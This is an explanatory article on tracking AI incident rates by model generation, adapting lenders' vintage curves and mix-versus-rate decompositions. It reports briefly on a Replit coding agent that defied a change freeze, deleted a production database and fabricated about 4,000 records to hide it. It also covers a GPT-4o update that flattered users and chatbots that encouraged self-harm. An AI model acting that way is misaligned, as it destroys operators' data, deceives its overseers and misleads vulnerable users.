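# Tracking AI incident rates by model generation

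## Why can an incident rate for the whole fleet mislead?

Tracking incident rates by model generation is a way to find out whether AI systems become safer from one release to the next. An analyst groups failures by the release that produced them and divides the number in each group by how much that release was used. Lenders have long done something similar with vintage curves, which track defaults on loans granted in the same period as those loans age. For AI, the method is still largely a proposal. It is needed because AI companies release new models while customers are still using old ones, so a single incident rate for all of them can change for reasons that have little to do with the quality of any one model.

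An *incident* is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted in a way defined in advance as unacceptable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, gives the example of a coding agent from the company Replit. Despite orders to freeze all changes, the agent deleted a production database and then made up about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a narrower definition that includes only actual harm, and it calls a potential danger a hazard. The OECD definition, as quoted by the website beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An agent that ignores an instruction but causes no harm may therefore have caused an incident under the wider definition, but not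 under the OECD's.

*Exposure* is the amount of use in which an incident could have happened, measured in units such as conversations, agent runs or miles. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents divided by the exposure over the same period, and the choice of unit can change the result. The *fleet* is all the models in use at a given time, old and new, and a *model generation* is a group of models from the same release.

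### Three reasons for a rising count

Most public figures on AI incidents are plain counts. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases drawn mainly from the press, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor, also built on news reports, reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, as Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports. That month's count is higher than the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025, which shows how much a count depends on the way incidents are gathered.

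Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, name three things that a raw count mixes together: how often use leads to harm, how much use there is, and how readily people notice and report what went wrong. The recorded number is roughly the product of the three:

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per unit of exposure × share of incidents that reach the record

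Suppose that use of AI tripled between 2024 and 2025 and that the same share of incidents reached the database in both years. A 55% rise in the count would then mean that incidents per use had fallen by almost half. If use had stayed flat, the same rise could mean that incidents per use had increased, or that journalists had reported a larger share of them. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives the example of a doubling in reported harms, which could come from more failures, better reporting, better detection or twice the deployment. Regulators can calculate crashes per million miles for self-driving cars, but for nearly every other use of AI, nobody publishes a comparable measure of use.

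Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from exposure for one kind of incident. They estimated how many conversations involve users in the United States seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. No public source counts these conversations, so they combined OpenAI's disclosures with traffic figures and applied OpenAI's percentages to all other chatbots. They estimate that exposure tripled, from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while harmful conversations increased by a factor of 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60% to about a third.

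When the same researchers put rough uncertainties on their inputs and ran a simulation, harm per use fell while use grew in 58.6% of cases, and harm per use rose in 9.8%. The rest were inconclusive. The researchers assumed that ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response in about 60% of these conversations until July 2025, in 20% during August and September, and in 8% from October. The two drops coincide with OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August and its update in October. A rate of one third for 2025 averages over these periods, so it is too low for the months before August and too high from August on.

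### An average with moving weights

Dividing by total use takes care of the growth in use. It leaves a second problem, because the rate that results is a weighted average. Each generation contributes its exposure times its own rate. Adding these contributions up and dividing by total exposure gives

R = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + … + sₙrₙ

where R is the fleet rate, r is the incident rate of each generation and s is its share of all use, with the shares adding up to one. R always lies somewhere between the best and the worst generation. It changes when a model's rate changes, and it also changes when customers move from one model to another while every rate stays where it was. That second part of the movement is the *mix effect*.

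In an invented example, an old model, A, causes 20 incidents per million sessions, and a newer one, B, causes 5. A has 60 million sessions and B has 40 million. Then a third model, C, arrives with a rate of 10 per million, and customers gradually leave A.

| Model | Incidents per million sessions | Sessions before (millions) | Incidents before | Sessions after (millions) | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
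| A | 20 | 60 | 1,200 | 20 | 400 |
| B | 5 | 40 | 200 | 50 | 250 |
| C | 10 | – | – | 30 | 300 |
| Fleet | 14.0 before, 9.5 after | 100 | 1,400 | 100 | 950 |

The fleet rate drops by about a third, from 14 to 9.5, even though the newest model, C, has twice the incident rate of its predecessor, B. The whole improvement comes from the retirement of A, which had a higher rate than either. If the 30 million sessions on C had run on B instead, there would have been 800 incidents and a fleet rate of 8. Using C instead of B therefore added 150 incidents, which the fleet rate alone doesn't reveal.

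The regression does eventually show up in the fleet rate, but late. Once A is gone and B and C share the work equally, the fleet rate is 7.5, its lowest yet. It then climbs to 10 as customers move from B to C, although neither model has changed. An engineer who looks for the cause at the point where the fleet rate starts rising will have the wrong date, because the regression happened when C was released.

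The fleet rate can also err in the other direction, rising even though every model improves. In another invented example, with two models, D's rate falls from 4 to 3 incidents per million sessions and E's falls from 20 to 15, a 25% drop for each. Over the same period, E's share of use grows from 10% to 50%, perhaps because only E can carry out long jobs by itself. The fleet rate therefore rises about 60%, from 5.6 (0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 20) to 9.0 (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 15).

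Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when one divides a population into parts. Here the later period is safer for users of D and for users of E, but more dangerous for all users combined. *Simpson's paradox in Covid-19 case fatality rates* (von Kügelgen, Gresele and Schölkopf, 2020) gives a real example from the first months of the pandemic. It compares a large Chinese study from February 2020 with Italian figures from 9 March. In every age group, a smaller proportion of confirmed patients had died in Italy than in China, yet the overall proportion was higher in Italy. Most of the Chinese patients were between 30 and 59, whereas most of the Italian ones were 60 or older. The larger share of older patients raised Italy's overall rate, just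 as the larger share of E users raised the fleet's.

The example with A, B and C is the same kind of case, though C fits only loosely because it has no earlier period for comparison. Neither A nor B changed, but the total did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a special case, Yule's association paradox, in which an association appears in the whole but not in the parts.

A reversal cannot happen if the models' shares of use are the same in both periods, or if every model's rate in one period is below every model's rate in the other. D and E meet neither condition, because the shares shifted and E's improved rate of 15 is still far worse than D's starting rate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations that put the chance of a full reversal at under 3% in randomly generated data. That figure offers little reassurance to anyone who measures AI, because a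 product launch is meant to move customers from one model to another, so shares will rarely stay the same. Even without a reversal, the fleet rate will overstate or understate the change in the models themselves whenever use shifts between models with unequal rates.

### Separating mix from rates

How much of a change is due to mix is a matter of arithmetic, and demographers settled the method long ago. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, published a way to split the difference between two rates into a part that comes from composition and a part that comes from the specific rates. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For each group, multiply the change in its share by the average of its two rates, and add up the results to get the mix effect. Then multiply the change in each group's rate by the average of its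 two shares, and add these up to get the rate effect. For D and E this gives:

| Model | Mix: change in share × average rate | Rates: change in rate × average share |
|---|---|---|
| D | −0.4 × 3.5 = −1.4 | −1 × 0.7 = −0.7 |
| E | +0.4 × 17.5 = +7.0 | −5 × 0.3 = −1.5 |
| Total | +5.6 | −2.2 |

The two totals add up to +3.4, which is the rise in the fleet rate from 5.6 to 9.0. The shift towards E raised the rate by 5.6, which equals the original fleet rate only by coincidence, and the improvement of both models lowered it by 2.2.

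Kitagawa also described a three-part version. It measures the effect of the change in shares at the old rates, the effect of the change in rates at the old shares, and the interaction, which is what is left over because both changed at once. For D and E, the parts are +6.4 for mix, −1.4 for rates and −1.6 for the interaction, which is negative mainly because E improved while it was gaining customers. The two-part version adds half of the interaction to each of the other two parts, as *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) explains in applying both versions to the changing make-up of jobs. Neither version is more correct, but a company that reports the split should say which it used, since it could defensibly say that its models' improvements lowered the rate by 2.2 or by 1.4.

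A new generation is harder to handle because it has no earlier rate. In the example with A, B and C, an analyst can assume that C would have had its rate of 10 all along. The entire fall of 4.5 then counts as mix, and the rate effect is zero. If the analyst instead gives C the earlier rate of its predecessor, B, the result is −5.25 for mix and +0.75 for rates, which makes the regression visible. The formula doesn't determine which convention to use, but the second seems more useful for judging a release.

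Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method requires only the rates and shares of each group, not individual records. An AI company could in principle let outsiders do this calculation without showing them any conversations.

An older remedy is standardisation, which applies each period's rates to the same fixed shares. At the original shares of 90% and 10%, the new rates of D and E give a fleet rate of 4.2, which is a quarter below 5.6 and matches the improvement in each model. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the idea in official mortality statistics to a quarrel in London. In December 1843 Chadwick proposed comparing the health of districts by their inhabitants' average age at death. Neison, an actuary, replied the following month that no two districts had the same age distribution, and calculated what each district's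 figure would have been with the age distribution of the metropolis.

Splitting by generation doesn't fully solve the problem, because each generation's rate is still an average over many kinds of users and tasks. Keiding and Clayton retell a Danish example that the economist Westergaard published in 1882. Among the Danish doctors studied, 341 died between 1815 and 1870. If they had died at the same rates as men of their ages nationwide, the number would have been 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But doctors lived disproportionately in Copenhagen and the provincial towns, where people died sooner. Using separate death rates for each type of district raised the expected number to 392, which meant fewer doctors had died than expected. Westergaard advised dividing the data further until doing so no longer changed the answer. For an AI model, this might mean separating coding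 agents from chat, as far as the number of incidents allows.

Even a careful split of an increase into changes in mix and changes in rates does not explain what caused it. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses Kitagawa's method on American death records, describes the decomposition as arithmetic that does not by itself identify any mechanism. If customers give their riskiest jobs to the newest model because it is the most capable, that model will have a high rate and a growing share for the same reason. The decomposition will divide the increase between mix and rates without showing this common cause.

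### An index for the whole of frontier AI

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance firm, made the most ambitious attempt so far at a fleet-wide measure, covering much more than one company's fleet. It built the measure for *Underwriting the Agent Economy* and hoped to find a figure like road deaths per vehicle-mile. Trout and colleagues say the available data cannot yield an actual rate, so they ask instead whether incidents or usage grew faster between 2023 and 2025.

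The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and one combined series each for OpenAI and Anthropic. The combined series include data such as banned accounts, moderation measures and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages active Gemini users, active ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) and business spending on access to models, which counts double. In principle each series starts at 1 in 2023. By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.77 and the usage index at 19.26, so incidents per unit of usage had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level.

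The direction of the result is fairly robust. Leaving out any one series gives a final figure between 11.2% and 30.9%. The result is still a fall in 35 of the 36 combinations that leave out two series. The exception leaves out both the database and the lawsuits, so the remaining data is mostly patchy company data.

The size of the decline is less certain, and Trout and colleagues list many weaknesses in their own estimate. They have only three annual data points, and several series have no figures for 2023. The incident index combines harm that happened, misuse that a company stopped in time, and allegations in court. Press attention grows with usage, which inflates the count, but routine failures stop being news, which deflates it. They suspect that the second effect is much stronger, and if so, the true decline is smaller than the one they found. Companies that spend more on detection also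 find more violations, which would make the decline look smaller than it is. The number of lawsuits depends on how willing lawyers are to bring them as well as on the amount of harm. On the usage side, reasoning models use far more tokens for modest gains, and user numbers measure how many people have adopted a product but hardly reflect how much they use it.

The appendix compares OpenAI's moderation actions and reports with the number of messages ChatGPT users sent. This comparison deserves more weight than it gets there, because it is the only one that takes incidents and usage from the same company. Between 2024 and 2025, actions and reports grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio fell by 12.5%. The combined index fell on average by more than half each year. Trout and colleagues attribute the modest decline in OpenAI's ratio to better detection, which may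 well be right. It could also be a sign that much of the index's larger decline comes from dividing one population's incidents by another population's usage.

None of these series distinguishes between models, which is the main difficulty in using them to compare generations. The rate could fall by 80% because every release was safer than the last. It could also fall that much because old models faded out while the newest release got worse, as with A, B and C, or because most of the growth came from harmless uses. For instance, the token count includes the AI built into Google's search engine, and a search summary can go badly wrong in fewer ways than an agent with access to a database. Trout and colleagues think that part of the decline reflects people learning where the technology works reliably, which is welcome but is not an improvement in any model.

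### What the fleet rate is good for

The fleet rate is still useful, because multiplying it by total exposure gives the total number of incidents, which is what matters to anyone concerned with the victims. In the first example, 450 fewer incidents occurred after C arrived, even though C was a step backwards. If D and E handled 100 million sessions in each period, incidents rose by 340, from 560 to 900, even though both models had improved. The standardised rate of 4.2 is the right figure for judging the engineers' work, but it doesn't measure how much harm occurred, because it describes a fleet that nobody used.

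The rate also has to be read alongside the amount of use. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the share of conversations about self-harm that went wrong fell by almost half, while the number that went wrong grew by 1.6 million. A public health service planning for these cases needs the number, and the share is of little help. Severity should also be recorded separately. Trout and colleagues find that the worst single losses seem to be growing, from a refund policy that an airline's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026. A count that weights every incident equally will miss this change.

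Even for questions about total harm, the right fleet is the one the person asking is exposed to. An insurer whose client has moved all its staff to C should expect 10 incidents per million sessions from that client, slightly more than the market-wide rate of 9.5. If the client stayed with A, the market-wide rate would be less than half of what the insurer should expect.

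## How do lenders follow loans by vintage?

A loan book, like a fleet of AI models, contains both old and new. Its loans were made under different rules and to different borrowers, and a single default rate averages over all of them. American bank regulators expect lenders to break that average down. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2024) explains that the groups of accounts in a card portfolio may carry vastly different risks, which an analysis of the total might mask. It lists vintage among the common ways to divide the accounts.

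A *cohort* is a group that starts at the same time and is followed by an analyst as it ages. A *vintage* is a cohort of loans granted in the same month, quarter or year. *Retail Lending* (2021), a handbook for examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), defines vintage analysis as grouping loans by period of origination, tracking each group, and comparing it with other vintages after a similar time on the books.

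### From loan records to curves

The lender assigns each loan to a vintage by its origination date and never reassigns it. The lender measures each loan's age in months since origination, so month six is July for a loan made in January and December for a loan made in June. For each vintage and age, it divides the number of loans that have defaulted so far by the number originally granted. The results go into a table with a row for each vintage and a column for each age. Plotting a row against age gives a *vintage curve*.

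Take an invented lender that makes three-year loans at the start of each year. In every vintage, 0.5% of the original loans default in the first year, 3% in the second and 2% in the third, and nobody repays early. The lender grants 100,000 loans in year 1, 200,000 in year 2 and 400,000 in year 3. At the end of year 3 its table looks like this:

| Vintage | Loans granted | Defaulted by age one | Defaulted by age two | Defaulted by age three |
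|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% | 5.5% |
| Year 2 | 200,000 | 0.5% | 3.5% | – |
| Year 3 | 400,000 | 0.5% | – | – |

Each row follows one vintage as it ages, and each column compares vintages at the same age. The empty cells are for ages the younger loans have not reached. On a graph, the three curves would lie on top of each other and stop at different points. If the loans from year 3 were worse than the others, their curve would start higher, and the lender would see this after one year.

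The percentages in the table are cumulative default rates, which can only rise and show how the whole vintage turned out. To see how risky the remaining loans are now, a lender can also calculate the default rate among outstanding loans, by dividing the defaults at a given age by the number of loans that have survived to that age. The choice of denominator hardly matters for the invented lender, whose 3,000 defaults in the second year are 3% of the 100,000 original loans and 3.02% of the 99,500 still outstanding after the first. It matters a great deal when many borrowers repay early. If 60,000 borrowers from year 1 had refinanced elsewhere by the end of their second year, only 36,500 loans would remain, and 2,000 defaults in the third year would be 5.5% of those but 2% of the original loans.

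The two are linked by a formula. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the default rates among surviving loans at each age, then

cumulative rate at age t = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₜ)

Demyanyk and Van Hemert (2007), in *Understanding the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, use this formula for American subprime mortgages (home loans with a high risk of default). They keep repaid loans in the count as loans that will never fall behind. Without that rule, a wave of refinancing would raise a vintage's curve even if no more borrowers had fallen behind.

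The height of a curve also depends on which event is counted. Demyanyk and Van Hemert mainly count delinquency, defined as 60 days late or worse. When they count foreclosures instead, the curves for older loans are only about half as high. In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) contrast the mortgages of one vintage that are "dead" by their twelfth month with the share of all active mortgages that are "sick" on a given date. Late payers can catch up, so the second figure can fall even if the lender's new loans are no better.

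### Why vintages must have the same age

*Seasoning* is the typical change in a cohort's rate as it ages. In *Consumer Risk Appetite, the Credit Cycle, and the Housing Bubble*, Breeden and Canals-Cerdá (2016) say that new mortgages usually default much less often than mortgages that are a few years old, and that very old mortgages are low risk again. For subprime mortgages the early rise was much faster. Demyanyk and Van Hemert estimate the odds that an average loan falls 60 days behind for the first time in a given month. These odds rose from 0.04 to 100 in the third month to 0.72 to 100 in the seventh, stayed almost level until the thirteenth, and slipped to 0.67 to 100 by the seventeenth.

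A three-month-old vintage will therefore look excellent beside a year-old one, whatever its quality. The remedy is to compare both at three months and ignore the older vintage's later results. Demyanyk and Van Hemert had data up to June 2008 and wanted to include loans from 2007, so they cut every vintage off at 17 months, though they could have followed the 2001 loans for years.

Lenders still use such comparisons. *2026 Credit Card Trends* (2026), from the credit bureau Experian, compares new card accounts by the share that fell at least 60 days behind within six months of opening. Among prime borrowers, who have good credit scores, this share reached 1.93% for accounts opened in June 2025, the highest in 12 months. Each account needs six months of history before it can be compared, so an account opened in October 2025 could not be included until April 2026.

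An early comparison can also turn out to be wrong. In *Vintage Effects in Loan Performance Models*, Haughwout, Tracy and van der Klaauw (2018) studied 20,368 fixed-rate mortgages that banks kept on their own books. They estimated each vintage's default risk relative to loans from 2002 and 2003, adjusting for differences in the loans and the economy, and repeated the estimate as more data came in. The 2005 vintage at first appeared to have 46% of the risk of the 2002 and 2003 loans, but the final estimate was that the risk was the same. The 2009 vintage's estimated risk went from 42% higher than that of the 2002 and 2003 loans to 17% lower.

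Haughwout and colleagues think selection may be responsible. The remaining loans become safer on average if the riskiest borrowers default first, and riskier if the best borrowers refinance first. Part of the movement may also be chance, since the whole sample contained only 1,718 defaults. In either case, a vintage's first-year results can justify investigating further but are a poor basis for a final judgment.

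### How growth hides risk

The invented lender's overall default rate would falsely alarm its managers. In year 3, 2,000 loans from the first vintage default, along with 6,000 from the second and 2,000 from the third, for a total of 10,000 out of 700,000, or 1.43%. In year 4, the lender again grants 400,000 loans, and the first vintage is no longer on the book because it has reached the end of its term. Now 18,000 out of 1,000,000 loans default, or 1.8%. The rate has risen by about a quarter, although every loan is as good as before. It was lower in year 3 only because more than half of the loans on the book were in their first year, when few default.

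Growth can also hide a decline in loan quality. Suppose the lender had granted 100,000 loans every year, which gives a steady overall default rate of 1.83%. It then doubles its lending by accepting borrowers who default twice as often at every age. In the first year of the new policy, 7,000 out of 400,000 loans default, and the overall rate falls to 1.75%. A year later, with the same lending volume and kind of borrowers, it rises to 3.2%. The vintage table would have shown the problem a year earlier, because 1% of the new loans defaulted in their first year instead of 0.5%.

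A partial remedy is to divide by an older and smaller book. The OCC calls this lagged analysis: the lender takes the loans that are late today and divides them by the balance that was outstanding six or twelve months before. The newest loans, which have had little time to go wrong, then no longer swell the denominator. For the invented lender, a lag of one year has this effect:

| Year | Defaults | Loans on the book | Ordinary rate | Rate with a one-year lag |
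|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10,000 | 700,000 | 1.43% | 3.33% |
| 4 | 18,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.80% | 2.57% |
| 5 | 22,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.83% | 2.20% |
| 6 | 22,000 | 1,200,000 | 1.83% | 1.83% |

While the loan book is growing, the lagged rate overcorrects and produces the opposite error. It divides defaults from today's larger book by the size of the earlier, smaller one, so defaults on the newest loans count in the numerator even though those loans are missing from the denominator. The lagged and unlagged rates agree once growth stops, but by then the correction is no longer needed.

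A lag works better where one event follows another after a known interval. Banks must write off a card debt once it is 180 days overdue, so most accounts that are a month or two late will either recover or become losses within three quarters. To estimate what share of late debt becomes a loss, the FDIC has its examiners divide the losses of the last three quarters by the balances that were late at the start of that period.

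Real lenders have this problem too. Banking Exchange's *Auto credit among growing risks, says OCC* reports that an official named Benhart saw signs that car loans were deteriorating in 2014, including larger losses per vehicle, and said that rapid growth in lending had obscured the delinquency and loss rates.

Demyanyk and Van Hemert found a similar illusion among fixed-rate subprime mortgages. The vintage curve for those granted in 2006 showed that they were doing unusually badly. Yet in August 2007 Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, said that serious delinquencies on fixed-rate subprime mortgages had been "fairly stable", which was true of all such loans together. Fixed-rate loans had fallen from a third of new subprime mortgages in 2001 to a fifth in 2006, so the pool consisted increasingly of older loans, which hid how badly the newer ones were doing.

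### Subprime mortgages before 2007

Demyanyk and Van Hemert's study is the best-known test of how much vintage curves can reveal before a crisis. Their database held about 8.7 million loans granted between 2001 and 2007. It covered about 85% of the subprime mortgages that lenders had packaged into securities, or more than half of all American subprime mortgages. In the unadjusted curves, the 2006 and 2007 vintages were the worst at every age. The 2001 vintage was the third-worst and the 2003 vintage the best, so there was no steady decline before 2006.

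The unadjusted curves reflect both the quality of the loans and the conditions they met. To separate the two, Demyanyk and Van Hemert fitted a statistical model to a random sample of one million loans. It estimates the odds that a loan becomes delinquent for the first time at a given age. The measured factors include the borrower's credit score, the size of the debt relative to the house's value and to the borrower's income, the paperwork, the interest rate, local house prices since origination, and unemployment. The model also includes a term for each vintage, which captures differences between vintages that the measured factors don't explain. Demyanyk and Van Hemert define loan quality as this *vintage effect*.

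The table's figures are in hundredths of a unit of log-odds. A value of 10 means the odds of delinquency were about 10% higher, and a value of 67 means they were nearly twice as high. The vintage effect is relative to 2001, and the measured factors are relative to the average loan.

| Vintage | New loans (thousands) | Vintage effect | All measured factors | Of which house prices | Vintage effect plus measured factors |
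|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 452 | 0 | +52 | +7 | 52 |
| 2002 | 737 | 5 | +18 | +5 | 23 |
| 2003 | 1,258 | 24 | −28 | −11 | −4 |
| 2004 | 1,911 | 50 | −34 | −16 | 16 |
| 2005 | 2,274 | 58 | −9 | −2 | 49 |
| 2006 | 1,772 | 65 | +45 | +21 | 110 |
| 2007 | 316 | 67 | +56 | +33 | 123 |

The vintage effect rises every year, which is the basis for the finding that loan quality worsened for six consecutive years. The last column ranks the vintages in the same order as the unadjusted curves, with 2003 best and 2001 third-worst. Loans from 2001 did badly because interest rates were high and the borrowers had low credit scores. Loans from 2003 and 2004 did well because conditions were favorable.

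Rising house prices did much to keep defaults low. While prices rise, a borrower who runs out of money can sell the house or refinance, so the lender never records a default. Demyanyk and Van Hemert conclude that rising prices between 2003 and 2005 hid how risky the loans were. Their results support this better for 2003 and 2004 than for 2005, when house prices lowered the figure by only 2 and low interest rates lowered it by 8.

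Demyanyk and Van Hemert also repeated the analysis with only the data available at the end of 2005, and the steady decline was already visible. This is a strong result because it rules out hindsight in the data, but the choice of method could still reflect hindsight. An analyst in 2005 would have had to think of adjusting for house prices when the unadjusted curves gave little cause for worry. The count of six years is a little less firm, because the last step, from 2006 to 2007, is too small to distinguish from chance, and the loans from 2001 did worse than those from 2002 when measured by foreclosures instead of late payments.

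### Worse loans or falling prices?

Gerardi and colleagues used data from the same supplier and put more weight on house prices. In their sample of 3.5 million subprime mortgages, 4.6% of the loans from 1999 to 2004 defaulted within 12 months, compared with 9.28% of the loans from 2005 and 2006. They then tested how much of the increase came from a riskier mix of loans. A model fitted to the early loans predicts a default rate of 4.55% for the later ones, slightly lower than for the early loans. A model fitted to the later loans predicts 9.30% for the early loans and 9.27% for the later ones. With either model, the change in the recorded mix explains none of the increase.

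Gerardi and colleagues think that some loan features had become more dangerous, especially large debts relative to the value of the house. But they call the change in the mix of loans "too slight" to explain the defaults, noting that the average loan from 2006 defaulted more often than the riskiest category from 2004. They believe the main cause was that house prices stopped rising in 2006. When they fitted models to data up to 2004 and then added the actual house prices for later years, the models predicted a large increase in foreclosures from 2007, though often a smaller one than occurred.

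In August 2005 a large investment bank estimated that a typical package of subprime loans would lose 17% if house prices fell by 5%, but it gave that scenario a probability of only 5%. A market index later implied a loss of 18.3%.

Despite their different emphases, both studies find that the recorded features of the loans changed too little to explain the defaults and that house prices mattered a great deal. They differ over what explains the remaining defaults. Demyanyk and Van Hemert attribute them to a decline in loan quality that the records did not capture. Gerardi and colleagues accept this as one possibility, but write that their own model may instead have misjudged the effect of house prices, which should be close to zero while a house is worth more than the debt and strong once it is worth less. They write that no research at the time had managed to distinguish between the two explanations.

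The same objection applies to Demyanyk and Van Hemert's adjustment. If their model overstated how much rising house prices protected borrowers, it would make the boom vintages look worse than they were. They partly addressed this by allowing the effect of prices to be nonlinear and to vary with the size of the debt, and the vintage effect still rose every year. Gerardi and colleagues also found direct evidence of hidden risk. Loans recorded at exactly 80% of the house's value defaulted more often than loans slightly above or below that mark, probably because many of the borrowers at 80% had taken out a second loan that the database didn't show.

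Breeden and Canals-Cerdá looked for a vintage effect in a simpler product, fixed-rate mortgages. They followed loans made from 2000 to 2009, including many to borrowers with good credit, until 2014. They first removed the effects of loan age and calendar date, which requires assumptions about how to separate them from vintage. They then controlled for the usual borrower and loan characteristics, and a strong vintage effect remained. Changes in the recorded characteristics explained only about half of the variation between vintages, and the unexplained risk rose from a low in early 2003 to a peak in 2007. It rose similarly among borrowers with poor, good and excellent credit scores, so reckless lending to subprime borrowers cannot be the whole explanation.

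Their own explanation is that when loans become expensive, cautious people stay out of the market, and the remaining applicants are riskier than their credit scores indicate. In a Federal Reserve survey of loan officers, weak demand for mortgages coincided with riskier vintages (a correlation of −0.69, give or take 0.30), but reports of tighter lending standards did not coincide with safer ones. This evidence supports the explanation but doesn't settle it, because it covers only one housing boom and bust. Haughwout and colleagues list more mundane possible causes, such as inflated valuations, unverified incomes, and investors who claimed they would live in the house.

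A vintage curve shows clearly when one group of loans is doing worse than another at the same age, but finding the reason takes more data, and the answer is often disputed. Many card lenders keep what the FDIC calls a chronology log, a dated list of marketing campaigns, changes in the minimum credit score, new regulations and recessions. When a curve moves, lenders can use the log to narrow down the possible causes.

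### What makes loans easy to follow

A loan has a fixed start date, and a contract sets most of its terms on that day, so a mortgage issued in 2005 always belongs to the 2005 vintage. With credit cards, however, the bank can raise the limit or change the minimum payment years after opening the account, so a card vintage's later losses partly reflect those decisions. AI models that a company keeps updating after release are more like credit cards than mortgages in this respect.

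Lenders also know the denominator, the total number of loans, because they have to keep a record of every loan to collect the money. Those records include the great majority of loans that never cause trouble, while collections of AI incidents usually contain only the failures.

The event is clear because regulators define it in days. Banks must write off a card debt after 180 days without the required payments and a fixed-term consumer loan after 120. But a bank can make a vintage look better than it is by "re-aging" an overdue account, which means declaring it up to date although the borrower has not paid everything that was due. FDIC examiners are supposed to check whether re-aging merely delays the recognition of losses, and whether a change in the timing of write-offs has affected the figures.

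Finally, there are many loans, and many of them default. Gerardi and colleagues had about 232,000 defaults across their early and late loans, enough to compare vintages within narrow categories of borrower. Haughwout and colleagues had only 1,718 defaults across ten years of lending, so their estimates for single vintages are more uncertain. For the 2009 vintage, the margin of error included both a risk well below that of the earlier loans and one slightly above it.

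## What counts as a model generation, and how is its use measured?

An AI model can change after its release while keeping its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, each involving new training. An analyst tracking incident rates has to decide whether to count GPT-4o as one generation or at least six. The analyst also needs to know how much people used each generation, which outsiders rarely know.

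### Family, snapshot or configuration

A *family* is every version of a model that shares a name, such as GPT-4o. A *snapshot* is one fixed set of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and developers often identify it by a date. A *configuration* is a snapshot plus its system prompt (standing instructions that the developer adds to every conversation), the safeguards that block certain requests or answers, and the tools the model can use.

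| Grouping | A new cohort starts when the developer | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Family | launches a model under a new name | Is the product line becoming safer over the years? |
| Snapshot | changes the weights | Did a round of training make the model worse? |
| Configuration | changes the weights, system prompt, safeguards, tools or access | Did the product that people used become more dangerous, for whatever reason? |

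*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Many companies host the same model, and 23 providers in the study's sample offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Li and colleagues argue that what a customer uses is a "service object", a model variant run by a particular provider at a particular time, with its own speed, price and reliability. They measured these technical differences but not harm. Incident rates probably also differ between hosts, since one may add a safety filter that another leaves out.

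### Four days of a sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on 29 April that paid users were still waiting, in a post quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

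Grouping by family would almost hide this episode. If the update tripled the rate of some kind of incident for four days of a 30-day month, with steady use, GPT-4o's rate for the month would rise by only 27%. Grouping by snapshot would show the tripling, but would combine the days before and after the change to the system prompt. Only grouping by configuration could show whether the new prompt helped. Dates alone cannot separate the versions, because two snapshots were running under one name on 29 April, so the developer's logs have to record which version produced each answer.

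The old snapshot had the same weights when it returned, so its new incidents belonged with its earlier ones, with a gap of a few days in the record. If OpenAI restored it with a different system prompt, however, the configuration was new.

OpenAI can evidently compare snapshots of a model. According to a June 2025 entry in its *Model Release Notes*, it withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini after less than a week because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. The entry doesn't give the number of flags or the amount of use.

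The same notes record subtler changes. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 spends reasoning at some settings. It also reduced another setting by mistake and restored it on 4 February. Since October 2025 ChatGPT has sent conversations with signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, even if the user selected a different non-reasoning model. If an analyst grouped incidents by the model the user selected, an older model could appear to improve because a newer one was handling its most dangerous conversations. Analysts should assign both the incident and the exposure to the model that answered.

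A single conversation can also span more than one model generation. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued on newer models. For long conversations, the analyst may therefore have to count individual answers.

### A new button on Grok

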